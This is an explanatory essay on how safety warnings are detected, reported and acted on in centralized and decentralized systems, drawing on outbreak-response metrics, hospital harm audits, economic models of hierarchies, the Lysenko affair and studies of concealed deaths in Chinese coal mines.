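# How Centralized and Decentralized Research Systems Handle Safety Warnings

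## How does a safety warning travel, and what makes a system centralized?

A safety warning is information about a danger that someone has noticed and could pass on. For example, a doctor sees a pneumonia that fits no known disease, an engineer finds a crack in a part already in service, or a security researcher discovers that a stranger could take over a widely used program. Safety-relevant information is a broader term for any observation suggesting that a technology, organism or process could cause serious harm, including accidents, known flaws and bad test results. The person who makes the observation can rarely remove the danger alone. The power to ground the fleet or withdraw the product usually belongs to someone else, who may be several levels up or in a different organization. Removing the danger therefore usually depends on whether the warning reaches that person and whether they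 act on it.

How a safety warning travels depends partly on how a country or an industry organizes its work. In a centralized system, a single authority directs the work and decides who may disclose what. In a decentralized system, many organizations choose their own work, and each can disclose or act without asking a common superior. A single authority can order everyone to report and, once it knows of a danger, can intervene everywhere at once. When many organizations work independently, a warning can get out through more than one of them. Both systems still lose warnings, though often at different points.

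### Five stages, and the arithmetic of small losses

Someone first has to notice a problem and recognize that it is dangerous. That person or a colleague then has to record it in a form that others can find. The record has to reach someone with the power to intervene, and that person has to act. Finally, someone has to tell outsiders who face the same risk, such as other hospitals, other airlines, foreign governments or the public.

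If each of the five stages passes on 80 percent of the warnings that reach it, only about 33 percent get through all five, because the rates multiply (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 90 percent per stage the figure is 59 percent, and at 95 percent it is still only 77 percent. A single bad stage greatly reduces the total. If four stages pass on 80 percent and one passes on 30 percent, about 12 percent of warnings get through. Perfecting one of the good stages would raise that only to 15 percent, while raising the bad stage to 80 percent would bring it to 33 percent.

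In 2021 Thomas Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target: health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one day of detecting it, and complete the early response within seven days after that. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, applied the target to 1,435 events in Thailand. The on-time rates were 85 percent for detection, 73 percent for notification and 83 percent for response, but only 50 percent of events met all three targets. That is close to the 52 percent expected if the three outcomes were independent, so the failures fell largely on different events. If they had fallen on the same events, up to 73 percent could have met all three targets. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* reports the same pattern for 58 events in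 Cambodia, where the rates were 62, 88 and 86 percent and 48 percent of events met all three targets.

This makes the problem hard to see from inside any one office. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, an earlier review of five countries, found median times of six days to detect an event, less than a day to notify and eight days to respond. These are close to the targets of seven days, one day and seven days, yet only 27 percent of events met all three.

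Thai law requires health workers to report the most dangerous diseases, such as Ebola and plague, within three hours. For these diseases, timely notification rose to 95 percent and timely response to 99 percent, but timely detection was only 71 percent. The law may not be the only reason for the high figures, since a suspected case of Ebola gets attention anyway. But a duty to report can only work after someone has recognized that there is something to report.

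Outbreak figures omit outbreaks that nobody recorded. Investigators can avoid this problem by finding the harm themselves and then checking how it was handled. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the US health department, did this for a sample of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. Their reporting and surveillance systems had captured 94 and missed 49 percent, and the auditors could not tell whether the remaining 16 percent had been captured. Of 48 captured events with enough information to follow, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 of those led to some improvement. If the 48 are typical of captured events,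 between 8 and 12 percent of all the harm events led to a change that might prevent a repeat.

Fear explains less of this than one might expect, because in 46 percent of the missed cases staff did not regard what had happened as harm. They took it for a known complication or an ordinary side effect. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture serious events than temporary ones. They often failed to report events to outsiders even where the law required it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* counted 15 captured events that hospitals had to report to federal or state authorities, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* notes that patients heard about roughly a third of the events. It also notes that in 2012 the inspector general had found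 hospitals missing 86 percent of events, so capture can improve a good deal.

A system that passes on every warning has a different problem: if the threshold for reporting is too low, reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies this risk after reviewing incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. Dropping false alarms is therefore useful, but they can look much the same as real ones when someone has to decide which to drop.

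### Incidents and near misses

How a safety warning travels depends heavily on which events people think are worth reporting. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. They call the harmless ones near misses, and use "issue" or "hazard" for a flaw that has not yet led to any event. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, instead uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard".

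The wider definition is better for following warnings, because most of the information comes from events that did no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. An authority that asks only about harm will therefore learn only a small part of what its front-line staff know. Near misses are also the easiest events to keep quiet about, since there is no victim to ask questions.

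### The principal–agent problem

Some people recognize a danger but keep it to themselves because speaking up would hurt them. Economists treat this as a case of the principal–agent problem. A superior (the principal) needs truthful reports from a subordinate (the agent) but also judges the subordinate by what those reports contain.

In an invented example, a mine manager notices gas in a shaft. Reporting it will close the shaft, and the manager will certainly lose 10 units of bonus and standing. A manager who stays silent loses nothing unless the gas explodes, which has a one in a hundred chance of happening and would mean a loss of 500. The expected loss from silence is only 5, so the manager is better off not reporting the gas. For the miners and everyone else, an explosion would mean a loss of 10,000, or an expected loss of 100, so they would much rather have the shaft closed. The manager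 may be competent and no more selfish than most people.

The superior could raise the penalty for an explosion above 1,000, at which point the manager would no longer benefit from staying silent. But a larger penalty would also give the manager more reason to conceal an explosion after it happened. The alternative is to make reporting less risky through a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from punishment for reporting, usually even if their report proves mistaken. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. That figure reflects stated intentions, and other studies in Wei and Heim's review found that fear of exposure persists even where reporting is anonymous.

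A safe harbor for people who report problems sometimes protects the person at fault, because the two can be the same person. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely manage both to help people learn from mistakes and to hold people responsible for them, because the prospect of a fine discourages reports that others would learn from. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

In a large organization, the problem recurs at every level, because the mine manager's superior also has a superior and doesn't look any better for forwarding bad news. If reports have to pass through four offices and each forwards 80 percent of those it receives, the passing-on stage alone loses 59 percent of them. Direct reporting is meant to avoid these steps by letting the front line report to the national level without going through local superiors. It does not help if the people at the top would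 rather not know. Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on them.

All of this also applies to private firms. A firm has agents, and it is an agent itself when it deals with regulators and customers. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, some firms that fear lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records. This removes the warning at the second stage, before anyone has to decide whether to pass it on.

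### Three questions inside the word "centralized"

People may call a system centralized because of who directs the work, who controls disclosure, or who collects the reports. These are often different parties within a single industry.

Who directs the work matters most for noticing a danger and acting on it. An authority that runs every laboratory in a field can halt a dangerous line of research in all of them on the same day. It can also spread one mistaken assumption to all of them, so that nobody looks for the danger in the right place.

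The number of routes by which a warning can get out depends on who controls disclosure. Suppose three organizations learn of the same danger, and each has a one-in-three chance of getting a warning through five stages, with an 80 percent chance of passing each stage. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70 percent. Firms that take the same legal advice or share the same blind spot will do worse. If one office must approve every disclosure, the warning has only one route, however many organizations know of the danger.

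Central collection of safety reports does not require central control. American airlines compete with one another, yet according to a study that Wei and Heim describe, the aviation regulator's reporting systems capture an estimated 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One central system supplied most of the reports, and at least ten others contributed. A single national government can also collect reports in a decentralized way. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, and Wei and Heim argue that this fragmentation makes the data difficult to combine.

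All three are separate from whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy, which concerns how it chooses and removes its rulers. The United States, a democracy, built the atomic bomb in a secret state program that directed the research and controlled every disclosure. China is an autocracy, but *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu, 2011) describes it as a "regionally decentralized authoritarian system", in which the central government controls personnel while lower levels of government run most of the economy. Administration can also change without a change of regime. China loosened and then tightened central control over coal mine regulation around the turn of the century, and *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) links the decentralized period to higher death rates. Regime type does affect disclosure, since a government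 that censors the press blocks one way for warnings to reach the public, but it does not determine who directs the work or where the reports go.

Most real systems mix centralized and decentralized elements. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, describes authority during the Wuhan outbreak as "simultaneously centralized and decentralized", with local disease control centers that in practice answered to local governments. Chinese mines have had both local supervisors and a national inspectorate, which had about 3,000 inspectors according to a 2015 presentation by Shang. American industry is a decentralized market made up of hierarchical firms. An engineer at a private company may have as many superiors between herself and the public as a civil servant has, and competition between companies doesn't help if her warning never leaves the firm.

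The table sets out the formal arrangements in the main cases. Practice often departs from them.

| Case | Who directs the work | Who controls disclosure | Who collects reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic research | Laboratories and their funders | Authors and journals | No single body |
| State-run industry | A ministry | The ministry and its political superiors | The ministry |
| Chinese coal mines | Mining companies, state-owned and private | Mostly local officials | Local governments and a national inspectorate |
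| Outbreaks in China | Hospitals and local health authorities | Local and national government | A national reporting network |
| Outbreaks in the US | Hospitals, state and local health departments | Each of them | State health departments, then a national agency |
| Secret US state programs | The federal government | The federal government | The program itself |
| Other US laboratories | Universities, companies, agencies | Each institution, within its legal duties | Several agencies |
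| Software flaws in the US | Software makers and independent researchers | The finder, often by agreement with the maker | Makers and public catalogues |
| Software flaws in China | Software makers and independent researchers | Finders, within limits that the state sets | A government ministry |
| US aviation | Airlines and manufacturers | Companies, crews and the regulator | NASA for confidential reports, the regulator for mandatory ones |
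| AI labs in the US and Europe | Competing companies | The companies, beyond what the law requires | State authorities in the US; national and EU regulators in Europe |
| AI labs in China | Competing companies, under state guidance | The companies and the state | Government agencies |

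## Do many independent researchers catch more errors than one coordinated program?

### Knowledge that stays local

The best-known argument for decentralization comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered in pieces among many people. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as which machine is idle. A planner has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that may matter. Hayek concluded that planners should leave decisions that depend on local circumstances to the "man on the spot".

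This helps explain why people near the bottom of an organization usually notice dangers first. A nurse may know that one model of pump sticks when the ward is cold, but a form with a box for "equipment failure" doesn't record that detail. The argument also supports letting a worker stop a machine without asking anyone.

Hayek's theory gives much less reason to expect a decentralized system to pass warnings on, because it relies on prices to carry information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize without knowing why. But a price reflects a danger only if buyers already know about it. If an engineer finds a crack in a part, other users of that part need to know exactly what the engineer found. Some dangers also can't be recognized from one place. If ten hospitals each see one unusual case of pneumonia, each case looks like chance until someone compares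 all ten. Hayek accepted that people with local knowledge also need information from elsewhere. He also conceded that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, although he thought choosing them would be hard.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, modeled how organizations combine the judgments of people who sometimes reject good projects or accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, their word for a system with several independent decision-makers, one approval is enough. The two systems therefore produce different errors even when the people in them are equally competent.

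The model also works for warnings if "approving" means treating something as dangerous. Suppose each screener independently flags a real hazard with probability 0.7 and a harmless case with probability 0.2. If two screeners must both flag a case, 49 percent of real hazards are treated as dangerous (0.7 × 0.7), along with 4 percent of harmless cases (0.2 × 0.2). If one flag is enough, a hazard is missed only when both screeners miss it, so 91 percent of real hazards are treated as dangerous (1 − 0.3²), along with 36 percent of harmless cases (1 − 0.8²).

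| Rule for passing on a warning | Real hazards passed on | Harmless cases passed on |
|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 70% | 20% |
| Both of two must agree | 49% | 4% |
| Either of two is enough | 91% | 36% |
| All five must agree | 17% | 0.03% |
| Any one of five is enough | 99.8% | 67% |
| At least three of five must agree | 84% | 6% |

The better design depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 cases are real hazards. Two screeners who have to agree will pass on about 5 of the hazards and 40 false alarms. If either can pass on a warning alone, they will pass on about 9 hazards and 356 false alarms. The looser rule catches about 4 more hazards but adds about 317 false alarms, so it is better if a missed hazard does more than about 75 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed pandemic easily meets that threshold, but a minor software flaw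 may not. The calculation assumes that people keep reading the warnings, and they may stop after 356 false alarms.

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees, in which a set number of members have to agree. In the example, a rule of three out of five does better than a single screener on both counts. The five members can work without a common boss, but they have to send their judgments to the same place.

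Independence is a disadvantage when researchers are deciding whether to start something dangerous. Suppose five laboratories are considering the same hazardous experiment, and each has a 70 percent chance of recognizing the danger and holding back. The chance that at least one laboratory runs the experiment is 83 percent if each can go ahead alone, but only 0.2 percent if all five have to approve.

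All these figures assume that the screeners' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same source half the time, and reach the same verdict when they do, the "any one of five" rule catches only 85 percent of hazards. Two independent screeners would catch more. Shared beliefs reduce the gain in the same way.

### Researchers who share everything

Researchers can lose their independence by reading each other's results. Zollman (2007) gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four medical researchers, who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who favor the new treatment try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials come out slightly against it, which has a 16 percent chance of happening. If all four share their results, every estimate falls below 0.5 and nobody tries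 the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other trial, her estimate would still have been 0.56, and she would have tried the treatment again.

Zollman simulated small groups of researchers and found that groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbors' results settled on the truth more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but took much longer. Researchers who share all their results could similarly miss a real hazard if two reassuring early studies persuade everyone to stop looking.

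Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the result was fragile. Zollman had compared treatments that worked 50 and 50.1 percent of the time. With ten researchers, the advantage of limited communication fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 percent. Larger groups gained little from limited communication even in Zollman's original comparison. Groups of 100 that shared all their results were right 99.12 percent of the time and needed 20 rounds on average, while groups whose members saw only their neighbors' results were always right but needed 1,977 rounds.

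Limited communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data and a difference that is hard to see. New hazards often meet these conditions, but a long delay in recognizing a real hazard can be disastrous. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to let researchers share all their data and to use other methods to keep them from settling on an answer too early, such as demanding more evidence before anyone considers a question closed. Stubborn researchers who keep testing an unpopular idea also help. This seems the better policy for safety, and a centralized program could adopt it too by paying one team to keep investigating.

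### Evidence from drugs and genes

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested the idea on real research. From 3,363 articles, they collected 51,292 claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared these claims with a large experiment in which robots had measured the same effects, and counted a claim as replicated if the experiment showed a change in the same direction. To study centralization, they used 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and concerned effects that held up across experimental conditions.

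They measured centralization with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly authors share the papers about a claim. It is zero if they have all written the same number and rises if a few people have written most of them. The odds of replication for the most centralized claims were 0.36 times the odds for the least centralized ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). For example, if one of the least centralized claims had a 75 percent chance of replicating, one of the most centralized would have a 52 percent chance. Among claims with many supporting papers, the predicted probability of replication was about 45 percent higher for decentralized communities. A widely supported claim whose papers all came from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

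"Centralized" here means only that a few prolific authors dominate a topic, though they can't stop others from publishing. The study also can't show that centralization causes unreliable results, because outside laboratories may prefer to work on effects that are easy to reproduce. A claim only had to get the direction right to pass, so about half would have passed by chance, and 56 percent of the full set passed.

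Later work is mostly consistent with this but does not strongly confirm it. *Detecting signal from science* (2020) found that research was most likely to replicate when socially and institutionally independent teams focused on the same question. Trusting top journals and top scientists did not help identify robust findings. But this study shares authors with the 2019 study and used the same robotic experiment, so it is hardly an independent test. *Replication Studies* (2026), a survey of 86 replications, found that teams sharing an author with the original study reported inconsistent results in 1 of 26 cases, while independent teams did so in 14 of 60. Independent teams may be more critical, or they may be worse at reproducing the original method.

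*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) argues that scientists need shared methods and colleagues to understand and trust each other's work, but that the more they share, the less their agreement proves.

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, checked published statements about protein interactions against large-scale experiments. They found that statements about popular proteins were more often wrong, and that repeated independent testing distorted the overall evidence. This resembles the false alarms of a polyarchy. If 20 laboratories look for an effect that does not exist, and each has a 5 percent chance of finding it anyway, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. That laboratory is the most likely to publish. Independent checks are therefore much less useful if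 researchers don't publish the ones that found nothing.

### Lysenko and Soviet biology

A state can do far more to protect an error than a few prolific authors can. In the late 1920s Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, proposed chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring, which he said would greatly increase yields. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that four specialists called the technique promising in an agricultural newspaper in November 1929, but advised thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. The authorities ignored them and ordered the technique's immediate use in 1931. By 1935 it had proved too laborious to be practical, and it sometimes reduced germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, and in 1938 Lysenko became president of the national academy of agricultural sciences.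 In 1940 the authorities arrested his most prominent opponent, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943.

Some biologists kept criticizing Lysenko until August 1948, when the academy held a session that Stalin had approved. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight recanted at once, and in the end only Joseph Rapoport refused. Officials dismissed or demoted several thousand people, and textbooks and mutant strains were destroyed. Genetics did not fully return to Soviet education until after 1964.

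Specialists published warnings before the technique spread, and after the war biologists sent the Central Committee many letters of warning. The Soviet leaders chose not to act on them, and by punishing the critics they made later errors harder to notice. Reports of success were also unreliable. Pavel Luk'ianenko had bred a rust-resistant wheat using genetics, but he told the 1948 session that his work rested on the biology Lysenko promoted.

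Stalin's terror makes this an extreme case, and a coordinated research program does not have to punish dissent. The same government spared physics because nuclear research had military value, and a planned session to condemn quantum theory and relativity never took place. Physicists later helped the biologists. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programs, signed a letter against Lysenko, and he lost the academy's presidency. It also helped that geneticists outside Soviet control had kept working, and the discovery of the double helix made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to people outside biology.

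### When nobody has to act

A correct minority can also lose in a field where nobody is in charge. Zollman (2025) explains this in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a game in which people take turns guessing whether a bag holds more red or more blue marbles. Each person draws three marbles in private and hears the earlier guesses. Suppose the first three people say "red" and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel the fourth person's evidence, and the second guess is slight further evidence for red. The fourth person therefore says "red" too, and so does everyone after that, even if most of the marbles are blue. Laboratory experiments broadly confirm that groups waste information in this way. A hospital might likewise ignore its own doubts about a device because other hospitals keep using it. Hospitals would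 do better if they shared what they had observed, just as the players would if they showed each other their marbles.

Money and attention can have a similar effect. Duede and Evans describe how the early successes of AI programs based on explicit logical rules drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. No authority had banned neural networks, though the limited computers of the time also contributed to their neglect. Duede and Evans also cite research finding that after eminent life scientists died early, researchers who had never worked with them contributed more to their fields, often with new approaches.

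Independent researchers also have to check each other's claims to catch errors. Danchev and colleagues found that 89 percent of the drug and gene claims they collected had support from only one paper. Zollman points out that a researcher who keeps testing an unpromising idea bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit, so independent researchers may do too little of this testing. Even when a check finds an error, the correction may not reach everyone who believed the original claim. In one model Zollman describes, the correction interests only people who have already heard the error, so it spreads less far.

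Once a warning is public, each organization has to decide whether to act on it. If ten laboratories decide independently and each has an 80 percent chance of stopping a dangerous practice, eight will stop on average, but the chance that all ten will is only 11 percent. Eight out of ten is a good result if each laboratory endangers only its own staff, but not if the practice could start an epidemic, because the two that continue could cause one.

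## Why do officials in a hierarchy hide accidents?

A central authority could order all ten laboratories to stop the dangerous practice, but only if its subordinates told it about the danger. This is another case of the principal–agent problem, because a superior who punishes bad results encourages subordinates to report good ones. The evidence from China is unusually good because its government set numerical safety targets and published the results for several years.

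### What a feared ruler can learn

In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma". The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this idea. A popular ruler always sees signs of support, and an unpopular ruler is more likely to see them as repression increases. The same calculation works for accidents. Suppose half of a country's mines are safe, and safe mines always report that they are safe. If the managers of unsafe mines lie 10 percent of the time, 91 percent of the mines reported as safe are safe. If they lie 90 percent of the time, only 53 percent are, and the authority learns almost nothing from a good report.

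A ruler in this position can act as though there were trouble everywhere, which takes a lot of resources, or believe the good news and sometimes miss real trouble. In the model, moderately repressive rulers may risk believing the good news. Very repressive ones stop believing what they hear and send in the security forces anyway, because they lose little by doing so. The equivalent in mining would be to inspect every mine regardless of what its manager reports, which works only if the inspectors are honest.

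A freer press is another way to check on officials. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argued in 2009 that some dictators tolerate one for this reason, even though it also helps their opponents. Dictators with little oil depend more on a competent bureaucracy, so they have more to gain from newspapers that expose bad officials.

There is weak evidence from Chinese coal mines that newspapers improve safety. Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, found that provinces with more newspapers per person had fewer deaths per ton of coal. A typical difference in newspapers per person was associated with about 3 fewer deaths per million tons, which is hard to take literally because the average was only about 2.5. The association was also no longer statistically significant when they compared years under the same provincial safety official, and they called the finding very preliminary.

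### Death ceilings

In February 2004, China's work safety regulator gave each province "death ceilings", which were annual limits on accidental deaths in categories such as coal mining, railways and road traffic. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) examines the effects of this policy. Provinces had to report accidental deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* printed the figures alongside the ceilings. Provincial leaders risked their own promotion if deaths exceeded a ceiling. Many provinces then passed the pressure down to local officials through "no safety, no promotion" rules. Guangdong adopted the first such rules in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had them by June 2015.

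Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012. Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio above one meant a missed target. The number of ratios dropped sharply at one in all eight categories. If officials had simply counted deaths, there should have been about as many ratios just above one as just below it. Three quarters of the way through the year, there was generally no such drop, although coal mining was a partial exception.

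Safer workplaces alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because accidents are partly a matter of chance. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman gave the example of a province whose leaders were allowed 1,300 deaths but not 1,301. If the province averaged 1,300 deaths a year, and the deaths were independent, the total would typically vary by about 36 from year to year and would exceed the ceiling about half the time. The province would have to lower its average to about 1,230 to stay within the ceiling 98 percent of the time. Explosions that kill many people at once make the totals even less predictable. Real improvements would therefore lower the whole range of results, without a sudden drop at the regulator's ceiling.

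Officials could have caused part of the drop without hiding deaths, by closing mines in December if the total was near the ceiling. That is harder to do with roads, but road deaths, which made up nearly 80 percent of the total, showed the same drop.

Officials could also adjust the count easily. A traffic death counted only if the victim died within seven days, so officials had a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth day. In 2007 the regulator had to clarify that deaths at unlicensed firms were workplace deaths. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to reclassify or hide. Fisman said in the interview that he and Wang were claiming only that officials had found some way to fudge the numbers, not that deaths went unreported.

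Officials also had a reason not to report too large a drop in deaths. The regulator largely based each year's ceiling on the previous year's reported deaths, so a province that reported 10 percent fewer could expect a ceiling about 5 or 6 percent lower the next year. Fisman and Wang found no sign that anyone had inflated the figures to avoid a lower ceiling.

None of this rules out a real improvement. A province that cut its deaths from 1,500 to 1,305 and reclassified five of them would report the same total, 1,300, as a province that had 1,500 deaths and reclassified 200. The "no safety, no promotion" rules were associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points, from 19 percent, in the chance of exceeding a ceiling, although the estimate is imprecise. This may be because local officials made workplaces safer, or because they became more willing to help the province adjust its figures.

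*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015), an earlier study of listed companies, suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. Fisman and Wang found that firms with a former senior official among their top executives had two to three times as many deaths per worker as other firms. They found no public report of a major safety audit at any connected firm, compared with a rate of just under 5 percent at similar unconnected firms. Where provinces adopted the promotion rules, death rates fell mainly at the connected firms, as one would expect if inspectors began visiting companies they had previously left alone. Fisman and Wang found little support for the alternative explanation that connected firms were better at hiding deaths.

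The central government may not have minded some manipulation. Fisman and Wang point out that if it mainly wanted to limit public discontent, falling figures might have been good enough.

### How mines conceal deaths

*Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) examines 180 cases, drawn from accident investigations, court judgments and news reports, in which 1,053 people died. In 153 cases someone tried to hide the whole accident, and in the other 27 someone admitted the accident but reported too few deaths. The cases came from 26 of China's 34 provincial-level regions. Most involved small mines, but 19 percent involved large ones, and 68 percent of the mines had all the required licenses.

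Chinese rules put accidents into four classes, and higher levels of government investigate the more serious ones. In 25 of the 27 undercounts, the false figure moved the accident down by one class. For instance, after an explosion killed 36 workers at the state-owned Babao mine in 2013, the first report listed 29 deaths. The State Council, China's cabinet, investigates accidents with 30 or more deaths.

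| Deaths in the accident | Who investigates | Cover-ups in the sample | Share with local officials involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | State Council | 5 | 80% |
| 10 to 29 | Provincial government | 27 | 33% |
| 3 to 9 | Prefecture government | 74 | 16% |
| Fewer than 3 | County government | 74 | 7% |

Mine managers usually led the cover-up, but there was clear evidence that local officials took part in 30 of the 180 cases. The share of cases with such evidence rose steeply with the number of deaths. Officials have more to lose from a large accident, although investigators may also look harder for guilty officials after one. In 2005, after 36 miners died at the Jiajiabao mine, the owner hid 17 of the bodies in neighboring Inner Mongolia. The director of the coal industry bureau and the deputy director of the mine's rescue team helped plan the cover-up, and two senior county officials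 approved it.

Families often helped hide accidents too, because mine owners paid them to. Compensation in the sample was generally two to three times the national standard. After three workers died at the Baiyun mine in 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan (about $160,000) for each. The families received 1 million at once and were to get another 200,000 after a month and the last 100,000 after five months if the accident stayed secret. They declared that the men had died of a stomach disease.

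The press does not always expose hidden accidents. After an explosion at the Lijiawa mine in 2008 killed 34 miners and a rescuer, mine officials moved bodies, destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan, and the accident stayed secret for 85 days. Prosecutors later charged 10 journalists and 48 officials with taking bribes. Yang and colleagues note that local authorities have less control over newspapers based elsewhere, but they do not tally the accidents by who exposed them. Only 27 percent of the accidents came to light within two days, when rescuers have the best chance of finding survivors, and 5 percent took more than a year.

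Yang and colleagues call the penalties lenient, but their figures are mixed. Of the 80 cases with an official investigation report, the authorities fined the company in 84 percent, fined individuals in 74 percent, and sent suspects to the courts in 61 percent. They closed the mine or suspended production in only 11 percent. The last figure matters most to an owner, because a mine that reports an accident has to stop work until investigators have finished. An owner who hides an accident can avoid that stoppage and probably won't face another if caught. Several investigation reports mention the cost of a stoppage as a motive for the cover-up, and some also mention an approaching political event, such as a party meeting.

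Concealment and prosecutions have both continued. In October 2026 courts sentenced 41 people over fatal accidents at iron mines in Shanxi province for offenses that included bribery and failing to report accidents, according to China Daily's *41 sentenced over fatal mine accidents* (2026). A week later the same newspaper published *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026). Mine managers have only one hour to notify the county of an accident, so a false time can make a late report look punctual.

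### Did Chinese coal mines become safer?

The sample contains only failed cover-ups, so researchers can't use it to estimate how many succeeded. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the sample casts doubt on the official account that coal mining became far safer. According to official figures, deaths per million tons of coal fell from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019.

Concealment is very unlikely to explain the whole fall in the reported death rate. If mines had reported every death in 2001 and the true rate had not changed, they would have had to hide about 98 percent of deaths by 2019. If they instead hid half of the deaths in 2019, the true rate still fell by a factor of 24. Mines probably hid many deaths in 2001 too, which would make the real improvement larger.

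The government also closed many small mines, which plausibly explains much of the improvement. The death rate in those mines had been almost ten times as high as in large state-owned ones. Township and village mines produced about 35 percent of China's coal in 2003. If all the other mines had the lower death rate, replacing the small ones would have cut the overall rate by about three quarters. This explains only part of the decline, because the remaining mines would still have had to become more than ten times safer to match the official figures. The death ceilings may have helped as well. In a 2012 article in *The China Quarterly*, cited by Yang and colleagues, Chan and Gao argued that the ceilings encouraged local officials to comply with national safety targets and allowed their superiors to judge them on more than economic growth.

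The official record also includes some very deadly accidents. In May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed 82 workers, and by July the region's top mine safety official was under investigation for corruption, according to the Associated Press' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026). Zhang (2026) reported in *In China's coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety* that the county's party chief, also under investigation, had inspected the mine a few months earlier. It was the country's deadliest mine accident in more than a decade. Such a long gap fits the view that mines had become safer, because a death toll that high is difficult to hide, although an accident that killed 56 people at the Xinjing mine in 2006 was initially concealed.

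Coal mining probably became much safer, but by less than the official figures indicate. Underreporting still does harm, because special state rescue teams do not go to an accident that nobody has reported, and other mines can't learn from it.

### When provinces took control

More miners died when Beijing gave control of the largest mines to the provinces, so central control is not to blame for all of this. Jia and Nie studied China's 94 key state coal mines, which produced almost half of its coal. The central government transferred their management and safety supervision to provincial governments in March 1998, mainly because the mines were losing money, and took back safety supervision in February 2001.

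Mine death rates in 22 provinces rose by about half of their average level during the three years of provincial control. Higher output did not explain the increase. Provinces could presumably hide deaths more easily while they supervised the mines, so the true increase may have been larger.

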